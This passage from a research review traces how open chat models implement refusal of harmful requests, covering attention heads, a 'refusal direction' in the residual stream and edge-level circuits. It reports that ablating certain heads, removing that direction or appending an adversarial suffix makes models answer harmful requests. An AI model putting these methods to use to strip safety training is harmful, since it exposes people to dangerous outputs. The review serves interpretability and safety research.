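Despite the 90%, Tan described the work as largely negative and was sceptical that a crisp refusal circuit exists. One reason was that patching a single attention or MLP block had very little effect, while patching the residual stream had a large effect. He considered three explanations: many blocks might each contribute a little, the score might respond only near some threshold, or later blocks might compensate for the patched one. The threshold explanation looked unlikely, because the score rose smoothly as he increased the strength of the refusal direction.

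His evidence for the last explanation, self-repair, was that the refusal direction came back after he removed it from the residual stream. The earlier he removed it, the more came back, and when he removed it at the fifth layer, it returned almost to its original strength. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in his measurements the model writes much of the refusal direction after the fifth layer, so a large part would return even if no later component changed its behaviour. Showing self-repair would require finding later components that write more of it than they normally do.

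More seriously, the result didn't generalise. When Tan patched the direct heads on a large, varied set of harmful and harmless instructions, the score changed as before, but the model refused just as often. In his original pairs, the dangerous word is the last word of the instruction, and he suspected that the direct heads matter only for prompts of that form. If so, his eight heads belong to a circuit for one sentence pattern, like the Mary and John circuit, and other parts of the model process other harmful requests.

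Tan made less progress on how the model uses the refusal direction once it has computed it. The direction is almost perpendicular to the output vector of every token in the vocabulary, so it can't do much by itself to make "I" more likely. Later components must turn it into a preference for "I", and many seemed to do so. For example, the late attention blocks appeared to push strongly towards "I", but replacing their activations had not stopped the refusals, and Tan could not explain the contradiction.

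Three pairs of prompts are too few to establish a refusal rate. The negative finding about the eight heads is more reliable than the positive ones because it comes from the larger set of prompts.

### One head in Llama 2, or none

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) make the boldest claim for a small set of heads. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, they ablated each of Llama-2-7b-chat's 1,024 heads separately and found that most had almost no effect on whether the model refused, but a few had a large effect. Ablating only the most important head for each request raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 4% to 64%, averaged over three collections of requests. In Vicuna, a chat model trained from the same base model, the share rose from 27% to 55%.

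They also looked for heads that matter across a whole collection. On one collection, ablating a single head raised the share of harmful answers by 63 percentage points, and ablating three raised it by 72. The increase was smaller with four or five heads because the model began to write nonsense, which they counted as a failed attack. Scores on ordinary reading and reasoning questions fell only a little, so these heads seem to matter more for refusal than for general ability.

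However, the results depend on the kind of ablation. The figures above come from flattening the head's attention, so that it averages over all earlier tokens instead of picking out particular ones. Zhou and colleagues also tried shrinking the head's output almost to nothing. When they chose heads for a whole collection and shrank the outputs of one to five of them, the share of harmful answers rose by at most 3 percentage points. The ten highest-ranked heads for flattening hardly overlapped with the ten for shrinking.

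Zhou and colleagues infer that the important heads extract the information that a request is harmful, and that shrinking has little effect because the model has spare parameters that compensate for the missing output. Another possibility is that a flattened head does active damage. It still writes to the residual stream, but it writes a blur of the whole prompt, which later layers may respond to as they would to a harmless request. If the model still refuses when the head's output is removed and stops only when the output is scrambled, the head isn't necessary for refusal. The head's necessity score $N$ could then be high or close to zero, depending on the replacement value.

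In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues replaced the chat model's attention parameters with those of its base model, which had no safety training, and the chat model remained almost as safe as before. Finetuning must therefore have taught the model to refuse mainly by changing other parameters. The heads probably detect harm, an ability the model had already learned in pretraining, much as Lindsey and colleagues proposed for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

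Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, traced refusal to dozens of heads rather than one. They ranked the heads of four chat models by estimated contribution to refusal, then ablated up to 200 of them and tested the models on 50 harmful requests. Harmful answers became much more common as they ablated more heads. In one example, ablating 50 of Llama 3's 1,024 heads (about 5%) made it comply with a request it normally refuses. At around 200 heads, the answers became very short or incoherent.

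An older Qwen model, however, replied "I'm sorry, but I'm not sure what you mean by" in 4% of its answers with 100 heads ablated and 46% with 200. Matching answers against a list of refusal phrases would count these replies as refusals, although the model probably just could no longer process the question.

Huang and colleagues then trained models while switching off randomly chosen heads, so that no small group could become indispensable. Ablating the same number of heads afterwards did much less harm to the models' safety. The number of heads that refusal relies on therefore depends partly on how developers train the model, and a count from Llama 2 may not apply to a model with different safety training.

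### Heads for and against refusal in reasoning models

A reasoning model can recognise a harmful request while reasoning in text and still answer it. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from a model's activations whether the model will refuse. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted probability of refusal stayed high through the reasoning and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which close the reasoning and lead into the answer. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often.

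Yin and colleagues traced the drop to individual heads by running the probe on each head's output separately. A small fraction of heads, mostly in the deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. Before any intervention, two of the models gave harmful answers to about 32% of the requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set. Ablating 3% of heads brought that share below 10%. Ablating 10% of heads more than doubled the probe's refusal score, but they did not generate answers at that level because losing so many heads can make the text break down.

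The paper describes the 3% both as the cut-off for selecting heads and as a share of the heads already selected, so its meaning is unclear. If it means 3% of all heads, that is about 31 heads in a model with 1,024, far more than the six in Arditi and Obeso's experiment.

The probe may partly detect harmfulness instead of the intention to refuse, because its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its examples of compliance came from ordinary conversations. The ablation results don't have this problem, since they are based on the models' actual answers. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that self-repair limits what ablation can show, and that they mostly did not examine MLPs.

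Because these heads work against refusal, leaving them out of a circuit would push its $F$ above 100%.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, found heads that support refusal in Qwen3-4B, a model whose reasoning the user can switch off. A judge model rated 22.9% of its replies to harmful requests as harmful with reasoning on, and 15.4% with reasoning off. Switching reasoning off leaves an empty span in the text where the reasoning would go. They looked for heads that attend strongly to this span as the model starts to answer a harmful request, and found them mostly in the lower layers. With reasoning on, one such head attended instead to the word "assistant" in the template.

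Ablating these heads weakened the refusal signal more than ablating random heads did. Yan and colleagues describe this as a fall in refusal rates, but they measured it with a probe rather than by counting refusals. Their probe is better suited to the purpose than Yin and colleagues' probe because it compares harmful requests the model refused with harmful requests it answered. Still, the experiment shows only that the heads contribute to refusal, not how many refusals depend on them.

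### How much of refusal passes through the heads

*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) separates heads that detect harm from heads that write the refusal signal, and swaps the detection heads' output between matched harmful and neutral prompts in six models. In five of them, the swap changed the refusal heads' contribution in both directions. Putting the neutral output into the harmful run removed 19.5 to 34.6% of the difference in that contribution between the two prompts, while putting the harmful output into the neutral run restored 39.4 to 70.6% of it. Redundancy would explain why inserting the signal does more than removing it, since other detectors can keep the refusal heads active when the swapped heads no longer signal harm.

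*How Alignment Routes* (2026) examines a "gate" head that attends to the sensitive word in politically sensitive prompts. Ablating it reduced the output of five of the six later heads tested in a Qwen model, but by only 0.028 logits in the paper's example. The paper presents this as evidence that the later heads depend on many earlier components, rather than that one head decides the answer. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) likewise found no single head or attention layer in a small Qwen model whose ablation stopped refusals while leaving the text coherent.

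Heads are also only part of the mechanism. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), patching either attention outputs or MLP outputs shifted the final refusal signal, and the MLP effects were strongest in the later layers. Similarly, Tan found that replacing the early or late MLP blocks removed at least half of the refusal gap. Tan's eight heads alone, with every MLP ablated, would therefore almost certainly fail to produce a refusal. The evidence for sufficiency shows only that a few heads can trigger refusal when the rest of the model is working.

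The evidence that a few heads are necessary for refusal is weaker. Ablating a handful of heads has stopped refusals on one sentence pattern or with one kind of ablation, but the effect usually disappeared when experiments changed the prompts or the ablation. Ablating dozens of heads works more widely but also brings the model closer to incoherence.

There is no good evidence that any of these sets is minimal. Arditi and Obeso chose their heads with a cut-off on each head's individual effect, and Tan chose his by attention pattern, so neither checked whether fewer would do. Six heads have only 62 smaller non-empty subsets and eight have 254, so a researcher could test them all on a modest set of prompts. The harder problem is that a set found this way would be minimal only among subsets of those heads, and the model evidently has other heads that can do the same job.

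Arditi and Obeso found that the outputs of their six heads pointed in similar directions, so they averaged them into one vector. Subtracting that vector from the residual stream suppressed refusal, although suppressing the heads themselves had not. Other components were probably writing a similar signal, in which case the direction is a better candidate for a small mechanism than the heads that write it.

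## Does a single refusal direction amount to a small circuit?

Arditi, Obeso and five colleagues followed up on the averaged vector from Llama 2 in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They searched the residual stream directly instead of starting from heads, and in each of 13 open chat models they found a direction that controls refusal. That direction is one dimension out of the several thousand in a residual stream. But a circuit is a set of components, and any number of components can write to or read from a single direction. Later studies also found more than one direction that controls refusal.

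### One vector in each of 13 models

The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream $x_i^{(l)}$ at every layer $l$ and at every template token $i$ after the instruction. A candidate direction is the difference between the two averages:

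$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t).$$

A model with 32 layers and five template tokens would have 160 candidate directions. The researchers tested them on separate prompts and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour least.

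They then ran two causal tests. In the first, they removed the direction from the residual stream during 100 harmful requests, so the models could no longer represent anything along it. The models normally refused nearly all of these requests, but without the direction they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. In the second test, they added the direction during 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because the poses might strain the body.

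In the largest model of each family, removing the direction changed scores on exam questions, science questions and school maths by at most 1.5 percentage points. So the direction isn't necessary for the model's general performance, unlike the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small.

The effect varied a lot between models. On another set of 159 harmful requests, removing the direction raised the share of harmful answers from 7–10% to 78–84% in three Qwen models. In three Llama 2 models running with their default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), the share rose only to 4–23%. Without that prompt, it was 61–80%. With the prompt, then, Llama 2 can still avoid most harmful answers without using this direction, and Arditi and colleagues found that the prompt's safety guidelines don't fully explain why.

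Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof because they did not study how best to extract the direction. They also leave open what the direction represents. The name "refusal direction" describes its effect, and it could just as well represent harm or danger.

### Writers and readers

Suppose the bomb request has a value of 12 along the refusal direction and the table request has a value of 0. One attention head could have written all 12, or twenty components could have written 0.6 each. Removing the direction gives the same result in both cases, so the experiment can't show how many components are responsible.

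Removing one direction from the residual stream also affects a large part of the computation graph, because it changes a small part of what almost every edge carries. The largest model Li and Subramani studied has 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, and therefore up to about 705,000 edges. So although the intervention removes the fewest directions possible, it is one of the largest when measured by the number of edges it affects.

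Removing the direction shows that refusal depends on it, as a high necessity score $N$ would. Adding the direction shows that it can trigger a refusal when the rest of the model is working, as Arditi and Obeso's six heads could. Neither experiment tests a complete circuit, because neither identifies the later layers that turn the signal into an apology.

Arditi and colleagues took a first step towards identifying which components write along the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B Chat. They measured how much each attention head's output points along the direction and picked the eight heads with the highest values. They then appended an adversarial suffix, a meaningless string that stops the model from refusing. The eight heads now attended mainly to the suffix instead of the request, and they wrote much less along the direction. A random string of the same length had little effect. The heads'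 contribution therefore depends on what they attend to in the request. But the researchers used only one suffix in one model, and they chose the number eight themselves. They did not test whether those eight heads were enough, or whether fewer would do.

### Which blocks write the direction?

Siu and colleagues studied which components write the refusal direction more systematically, in four open models. They treated each attention block and each MLP block as a single component, and considered only those upstream of the layer where they extracted the direction. Each model had between 27 and 39 upstream components, including the embedding. To edit a block, they removed the refusal direction from its output and left the rest unchanged.

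They searched for a small set of blocks that, when edited, would have the same effect as editing every block. Testing every subset of the 27 components would take 134 million runs of one to four minutes each, so they used greedy removal in two stages.

The first stage started with all the upstream components and repeatedly dropped the least important one, judged by how well the remaining edits kept harmful prompts from building up a value along the direction. It stopped when any further removal would have left less than 95% of the full effect. This stage took little computation because the model didn't have to generate answers. In the second stage, the model did generate answers, and the search dropped blocks until any further removal would have lowered the share of harmful answers by more than five percentage points. The whole search took between 354 and 446 runs per model.

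| Model | Upstream components | Blocks in the final set | Share of upstream | Effect retained | Harmful answers when only the other blocks are edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 27 | 13 (5 attention, 8 MLP) | 48% | 88% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 29 | 11 (2 attention, 9 MLP) | 38% | 97% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35 | 10 (2 attention, 8 MLP) | 29% | 101% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39 | 11 (4 attention, 7 MLP) | 28% | 91% | 34.6% |

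The effect retained is relative to removing the direction once from the residual stream, which is how it can exceed 100%.

Siu and colleagues call these sets sparse, but the units are large. An attention block contains dozens of heads and an MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so 10 blocks out of 35 may be a much bigger part of the model than the 0.6% of heads that Arditi and Obeso patched. The percentages also leave out every block after the extraction layer, including those that read the direction and produce the words of the refusal, so even a perfect result would describe only the first part of a circuit.

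### Sufficient but not minimal

The paper states that its analysis relies on the sets being sufficient, not minimal, but its results section calls them minimal. By the definitions in this field, they are approximately locally minimal, because after the second stage, exempting any single block from the edits weakens the edits' effect by more than the tolerance.

The reported sets of blocks are not cardinally minimal. For Gemma 2 2B, the paper's own rerun with a different first-stage threshold found a set of 12 blocks that produced harmful answers to 78.5% of the test prompts, compared with 78.1% for the reported set of 13.

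The sets aren't unique either. At 55 to 73% of the steps in the second stage, two or more blocks were effectively tied for removal, and the search broke ties by block name. Siu and colleagues repeated the search with random tie-breaking, which gave them four sets per model. In each model, between 8 and 12 blocks appeared in all four sets. In Phi-4-mini, 8 blocks appeared in all four and another 9 in only some. The sets worked about equally well, as expected if several blocks can stand in for each other.

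"Sufficient" also has an unusual meaning here. A circuit is usually called sufficient for refusal if the model still refuses when only that circuit works normally. Siu and colleagues' sets are sufficient in the sense that editing these blocks stops most refusals. This resembles a high $N$, which a bottleneck also has despite its low $F$.

The complement experiment gets closer to the normal meaning. The researchers edited only the blocks outside the set, so the selected blocks were the only ones upstream that could write along the direction. Gemma 2 2B and Phi-4-mini still gave almost no harmful answers. In those two models, the selected blocks therefore write enough along the direction to keep the model safe, provided that everything else runs normally, including all the later layers and whatever the edited blocks write along other directions. The experiment doesn't show that 11 or 13 blocks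 could produce a refusal alone. It doesn't support even the weaker claim for Qwen3-4B, which gave harmful answers to about a third of the prompts when the other 28 components were edited.

Another of their measurements suggests that the blocks' contributions add up. At the start of the second stage, with nearly all the important blocks edited, exempting any single one made almost no difference, so no block could bring refusals back on its own by writing along the direction. Refusal probably requires the total along the direction to pass some level, which several different combinations of blocks can reach. This is like Chen and colleagues' ADDER gates, with a threshold at the end.

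The selected blocks also don't account for the whole direction. Siu and colleagues calculated how much each block contributes to the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and the selected sets made up only 50 to 63% of it. The rest came from blocks that the search dropped because each contributed too little. A circuit that had to rebuild the refusal direction accurately would therefore be larger than one whose removal stops refusals.

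### Half of the dimensions

Siu and colleagues also report that the refusal direction itself is sparse. They kept only the largest of its several thousand coordinates, enough to account for 95% of its squared length. Removing the direction using only these coordinates, 51 to 54% of the total, had 97 to 102% of the full effect. When they also limited the removal to the smaller sets of blocks, it kept 86 to 99% of those sets' effect.

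This is weaker evidence of sparsity than it seems. Siu and colleagues found that the coordinates of their refusal directions roughly follow a bell curve, with a few outliers. If a direction's coordinates follow a bell curve around zero, the largest 55% by magnitude account for 95% of its squared length, and the largest 10% account for about 44%. So "about half of the dimensions" is close to what we would expect for an arbitrary direction, as is their finding that about 10% of the dimensions retain up to half of the effect.

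They ran two controls. The first used only the smallest coordinates and had at most 15% of the full effect, but those coordinates contain very little of the vector by construction. The second rotated the direction at random, selected the same number of coordinates from the rotated vector, and had 0.6 to 11% of the full effect. From their description, the intervention seems to use the rotated vector itself, which is just a random direction. Removing a random direction probably wouldn't stop refusals even if all of its coordinates were used. A better control would keep the refusal direction and pick half of its coordinates at random.

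### A cone of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* whether the refusal direction is unique. They searched for directions with gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They counted a direction as a refusal direction if adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. The search optimised for both properties, with a penalty for changing the answers to harmless prompts.

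In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, removing the new directions suppressed refusal about as well as removing the difference-in-means direction, and adding them induced refusal more effectively. They also had fewer side effects. Removing the difference-in-means direction from Gemma 2 2B lowered its TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing the new direction lowered it to 51.4. Across models, the loss was about 40% smaller on average. So the difference-in-means vector contains some content unrelated to refusal, and a search for the components that write the vector would also pick up components that write that content.

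They then looked for whole regions of directions with the same two properties. Take $N$ perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ of length 1 and all their combinations with non-negative weights:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

If every vector in this set controls refusal, Wollschläger and colleagues call it a concept cone. With $N = 2$, it is a quarter of a plane, and with $N = 3$, it is one corner of a three-dimensional space. The weights can't be negative because a vector that pushes towards refusal along $b_1$ and against it along $b_2$ might have no effect overall. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions and tested them by sampling 256 vectors from inside them.

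Two perpendicular directions can each be necessary and sufficient for refusal. Suppose the model refuses when the total along $b_1$ and $b_2$ exceeds 5, and a harmful request has a value of 3 along each. Removing either direction lowers the total to 3, so the model complies. Adding 6 along either direction during a harmless request raises the total from 0 to 6, so the model refuses. Researchers who found only $b_1$ and ran the same two tests that Arditi and colleagues used would conclude that $b_1$ is *the* refusal direction.

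Alternatively, $b_2$ may matter only because of $b_1$. Removing $b_1$ in an early layer may change what later layers write along $b_2$, even though the two are perpendicular. To rule this out, Wollschläger and colleagues require representational independence, meaning that intervening on one direction must not change how strongly the model represents the other at any layer. They found several refusal directions that meet this stricter condition, and conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

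If refusal uses several independent directions, its circuit would be larger than any one direction suggests, because different components may write and read each direction. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that they traced only one direction, not the whole space. However, Wollschläger and colleagues found their directions by optimising for the effect, and a model can respond to a direction that it rarely uses. Their results show how many directions can control refusal. To find out how many the model actually uses, one would have to measure how strongly ordinary harmful requests activate each of them.

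### Directions for different kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, began with the different reasons models refuse. Besides requests for dangerous information, models decline questions that lack necessary details, tasks beyond their abilities, and questions that treat them as human. Joad and colleagues made 11 sets of such prompts and calculated a difference-in-means direction for each.

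In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, though a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Random directions in a space this large would have cosines close to 0, so these directions are generally far more alike than random ones, but far from identical. Ten of the sets used the same harmless prompts for comparison, which may have made their directions look slightly more similar. Directions for safety and content-policy refusals were closer to each other than to directions for refusals due to missing details or abilities.

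They tested the directions on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. Adding any of the 11 directions made the model refuse more of both kinds, and the trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones was nearly the same for all 11. Even a direction from incomplete questions made the model refuse dangerous requests. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced, such as a statement of policy or a request for more information.

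The 11 directions look similar partly because of the test, since adding enough of any of them makes the model refuse almost everything, which hides their differences. Removing a direction is more informative. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30 to 50% of the prompts in the four sets about missing details, missing abilities and human traits. Those refusals must rely on something outside the safety direction. A direction that Joad and colleagues made from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusals much more broadly. So one direction can cover many kinds of refusal if it comes from a broad enough set of prompts, but it is then an average of several directions, and the components that write it may differ between kinds of refusal.

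### Harm and refusal in one vector

Even within safety refusals, the difference-in-means direction may combine harmfulness with the decision to refuse, because models usually refuse the harmful prompts and answer the harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by using harmful prompts that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, and by asking it whether a request could cause harm.

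Their other results show that adding the harm direction can also make a model refuse, presumably because the model then judges the request to be harmful. The standard addition test therefore can't tell a harm direction from a refusal direction, and only the question about harm separated the two.

Zhao and colleagues also removed the template tokens that follow the instruction, where Arditi and colleagues extract their direction. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% in Llama 2 7B, from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 7B, and from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 8B. The computation at these tokens contributes to refusal, but the models still refused most harmful requests without it, so a circuit limited to components acting at those tokens would not account for the remaining refusals.

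### Early attention and late MLPs

If harm and refusal are different signals, different components may write them. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, an October 2026 study, compares the contributions of attention and MLP blocks in 18 pairs of base and finetuned models. The models come from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and have 1 to 27 billion parameters.

To measure recognition of harm, the researchers trained a linear probe on each block's output to tell harmful from harmless prompts. Averaged over layers, the probes did better on attention outputs than on MLP outputs in all 36 models, and the gap was largest in the early layers. The probes did not do systematically better after finetuning, so the base models could already recognise harm.

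To measure refusal, they converted the residual stream at each layer directly into logits, as if it were the last layer. They then compared a set of refusing words $\mathcal{R}$ with a set of complying words $\mathcal{C}$:

$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)},$$

where $z(h)$ are the logits for the residual stream $h$. The refusal that a block "writes" is the change in this score when the model adds the block's output, and the researchers compared this change between harmful and harmless prompts. MLP blocks wrote more refusal than attention blocks in all 18 finetuned models. Finetuning increased the MLP blocks' contribution in every pair, but the attention blocks' contribution in only 12. It also moved the writing towards the output. The last quarter of the layers accounted for a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive contributions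 before finetuning and 64% after it.

The increase in MLP writing is more reliable than its shift toward later layers. In a control on six pairs, the researchers gave both versions the same prompt without a chat template. The finetuned model's MLPs still wrote more refusal in all six pairs, but the share from the last quarter of the layers rose in only two.

In the causal test, they paired harmful and harmless prompts and replaced the outputs of a group of attention layers in the harmless run with those from the harmful run. Gemma 4 12B then refused 58 of 100 harmless requests, up from 14. When they also reset a few later MLP blocks to their outputs from the unmodified harmless run, refusals fell to 16. Qwen3-8B's refusals rose from 11 to 39, then fell to 14 after the reset. This is good evidence that the attention layers affect refusal largely through later MLPs. Resetting attention blocks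 at the same depth, rather than MLP blocks, removed much less of the change in the refusal score, and in two of three models it made the change larger.

The result doesn't hold everywhere. With reasoning on, patching the attention outputs barely changed the number of refusals in any of the three configurations tested. In Qwen3.5-9B, it had almost no effect with reasoning off either. The choice of MLP blocks also mattered little in Gemma 4 12B, where resetting a random set of later blocks removed 74% and 84% of the change in the refusal score (in the two patching directions), compared with 82% and 87% for the selected set. It mattered more in Qwen3-8B, where random sets removed only about 30%, compared with 65% and 69% for the selected set. In Gemma, the effect seems to be spread across many late MLPs, so there may be many equally good small sets, with no reason to prefer one.

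### Do the two accounts agree?

Siu and colleagues also found that attention carries the signal that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts. In all four of their models, attention blocks made the largest individual contributions to the refusal direction. MLP contributions were smaller and more spread out, and Siu and colleagues report that some worked against refusal. This seems at first to contradict "Attention Sees, MLP Refuses", in which MLP blocks write most of the refusal signal.

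The two studies measure different things in different parts of the model. Siu and colleagues' analysis ends at the layer where they extract the direction, so it excludes the late MLPs. Tan found that the refusal direction in Gemma 2B is almost perpendicular to the output vector of every token, so a block that writes only along such a direction would barely change a score computed from logits. The October study's measure would therefore attribute little of the effect to the early blocks that write the direction and most of it to the late blocks that turn it into words.

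Siu and colleagues' results also explain why most of the blocks they selected were MLPs, even though attention carries the signal that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts. The MLP blocks tended to write along the refusal direction on both kinds of prompt, whereas attention blocks did so mainly on harmful ones. A contribution that is the same on both kinds cancels out when a researcher subtracts the average for one kind from the average for the other, but it still counts towards the total that triggers a refusal. Removing it from the MLPs' outputs therefore helps to stop refusals, even in Qwen3-4B, where two of the selected MLP blocks contribute negatively to the difference between the averages.

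Together, the studies suggest that attention blocks pick up the harm in a request, that these blocks and the early and middle MLPs build up a value along one or more directions, and that later MLPs turn this value into refusing words. None of the studies tested the last step directly. "Attention Sees, MLP Refuses" replaces whole attention outputs, which contain much more than the refusal direction. One could instead remove only the direction in the middle layers and measure how much less refusal the late MLPs write. If they wrote almost none, the direction would be a bottleneck, and ablating it would stop the refusal. The smallest circuit would still have to include the components that write and read the direction, and the edges between them.

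## How small is the circuit when refusal is traced edge by edge?

In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Oscar Miró López-Feliu and Maya Ozbayoglu traced the edges on both sides of the refusal direction in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They report that 699 edges are enough to rebuild the refusal signal inside the model, and that a circuit from the prompt to the first word of the answer takes about 10,000 to 22,000. These figures describe how the model recovers after the researchers remove the direction. The circuit that makes the model refuse a harmful request and answer a harmless one could be much larger.

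### How EAP-IG ranks edges

The most direct way to test an edge is to patch it and see what changes, but this takes a separate run for every edge on every prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and the part of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before the refusal direction has 260,956. EAP estimates all the effects at once from gradients. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov proposed a version that usually finds more faithful circuits, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. It has six steps:

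1. The researcher runs the model on a prompt that triggers the behaviour, such as the bomb request, and records every component's output. This is the clean run.
2. The researcher records the same outputs in a corrupted run, where the behaviour is missing. This could be a run on the table request.
3. The model runs on several blends of the two inputs, usually five, from mostly corrupted to fully clean. For each blend, the researcher computes the gradient of the refusal score at each component's input, which measures how much the score would change if that input changed slightly.
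4. Each edge gets a score, which is the change in the sending component's output between the two runs, multiplied by the average gradient at the receiving component.
5. The researcher averages the scores over many prompts and ranks the edges by absolute value, so that edges that push against refusal can also rank highly.
6. The researcher keeps the top edges and discards any that don't lie on a complete path from the input to the output. If none of a component's incoming edges are in the circuit, it receives only corrupted values, so its outgoing edges can't contribute anything.

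In symbols, the score of the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} g_v^{(k)},$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ in the clean and corrupted runs, $g_v^{(k)}$ is the gradient at the input of $v$ for the $k$-th blend, and $m$ is the number of blends. With five blends, this takes about a dozen passes through the model per prompt, however many edges there are.

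EAP uses only the gradient from the clean run, which can be misleading when a signal is already stronger than it needs to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that heads A and B each send a signal of 4 to a later layer, which adds their total to the refusal score up to a maximum of 4, so either head alone is enough to reach the maximum. In the clean run the total is 8 and a small change makes no difference, so the gradient is 0 and EAP scores both edges 0. In EAP-IG's five blends, the total is 1.6, 3.2, 4.8, 6.4 and 8. The gradient is 1 in the first two and 0 in the others, so it averages 0.4 and each edge scores 1.6. In this example EAP-IG finds both redundant heads because the blends weaken both at once.

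EAP-IG can still miss important edges. On the Mary and John task, Hanna and colleagues found that the faithfulness of EAP-IG's circuits levelled off at about 60%, while that of circuits found by real patching quickly passed 80%.

Researchers usually test circuits of several sizes from the ranking and report the smallest one with an $F$ of at least 85%. For example, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search that starts with 30 to 300 edges and continues through 20 larger sizes. The result is the smallest circuit tested from one ranking, and a different choice of edges could give a smaller one that also reaches 85%.

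### Rebuilding the refusal signal

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ran the same harmful prompts twice, removing the refusal direction at every layer in the corrupted run. They measured the value along this direction at one middle layer, summed over all prompt tokens, instead of measuring the model's answer. They then searched the edges before that layer for a set that restores this value, and they call that set a reconstruction circuit.

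Tracing refusal edge by edge gave a connected circuit of 699 edges, or 0.27% of the candidates, with an $F$ of 98.8% and an $N$ of 93.9% on 64 new prompts. Since $F$ is far above the 85% needed to count as faithful, a smaller circuit from the same ranking might also have qualified.

A circuit can use a tiny share of a model's edges and a large share of its components. The total of 260,956 edges exactly matches a count that treats every attention head and MLP block as a node and counts each head's queries, keys and values as separate inputs. The queries and keys determine which tokens the head attends to, and the values determine what it copies from them. The part of the model before the chosen layer has more than 400 heads and MLP blocks, and 699 edges would be enough to connect all of them. Siu and colleagues counted whole blocks instead, and in their models 28 to 48% of the upstream blocks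 were in the final set, which is compatible with the small edge count.

### Restoring one number

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu next tested the 3,000 top-ranked edges from the same search, without requiring them to form complete paths. In full answers to 64 harmful prompts, the model refused 93.8% of the time normally and 6.3% with the direction removed. It refused 95.3% of the time when only these edges kept their normal values, and 20.3% when the researchers ablated them.

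The ablation also lowered the mean refusal log-odds from 4.94 to −9.73, while ablating each of three random sets of the same number of edges left them between 4.55 and 4.70. Three random sets are few for a control, but the gap is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it.

With the 3,000 edges still ablated, the researchers restored the normal value along the refusal direction at the middle layer, which is one number per prompt token. The log-odds rose to 4.10, or a 98.4% probability of a refusing first token. This recovered 94.2% of the loss (95% confidence interval 90.7 to 97.6%). Restoring the entire residual stream at that layer necessarily recovered all of the loss, because every ablated edge comes before that layer and the later layers then receive their normal input.

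So nearly all the damage from ablating these edges passes through a single dimension. This is less surprising given that the search ranked edges by their effect on the value along the refusal direction. Edges that affect refusal through other directions, such as those Wollschläger and colleagues found, could have ranked low. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu limit their conclusion to this ablation and this measure of refusal, and don't claim that refusal as a whole is one-dimensional.

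### Two stages or one?

The reconstruction circuit ends in the middle of the model. To reach the output, the researchers ran a second search from that layer to the refusal logits, again comparing normal runs with runs without the direction. They joined the 699 edges to up to 10,000 edges from the second search, and compared this two-stage circuit with one from a single search over the whole model. Here is the $F$ of each at four sizes:

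| Total edges | Two-stage circuit | Direct circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,699 | 70.5% | 54.9% |
| 8,199 | 84.5% | 73.6% |
| 8,699 | 84.9% | 74.4% |
| 10,699 | 85.6% | 71.1% |

The direct circuits in the table didn't have to form complete paths, which should have made it easier to score well. The first connected direct circuit to reach a similar level had 21,605 edges and an $F$ of 86.5%. That circuit and the largest two-stage circuit both had an $N$ above 99%.

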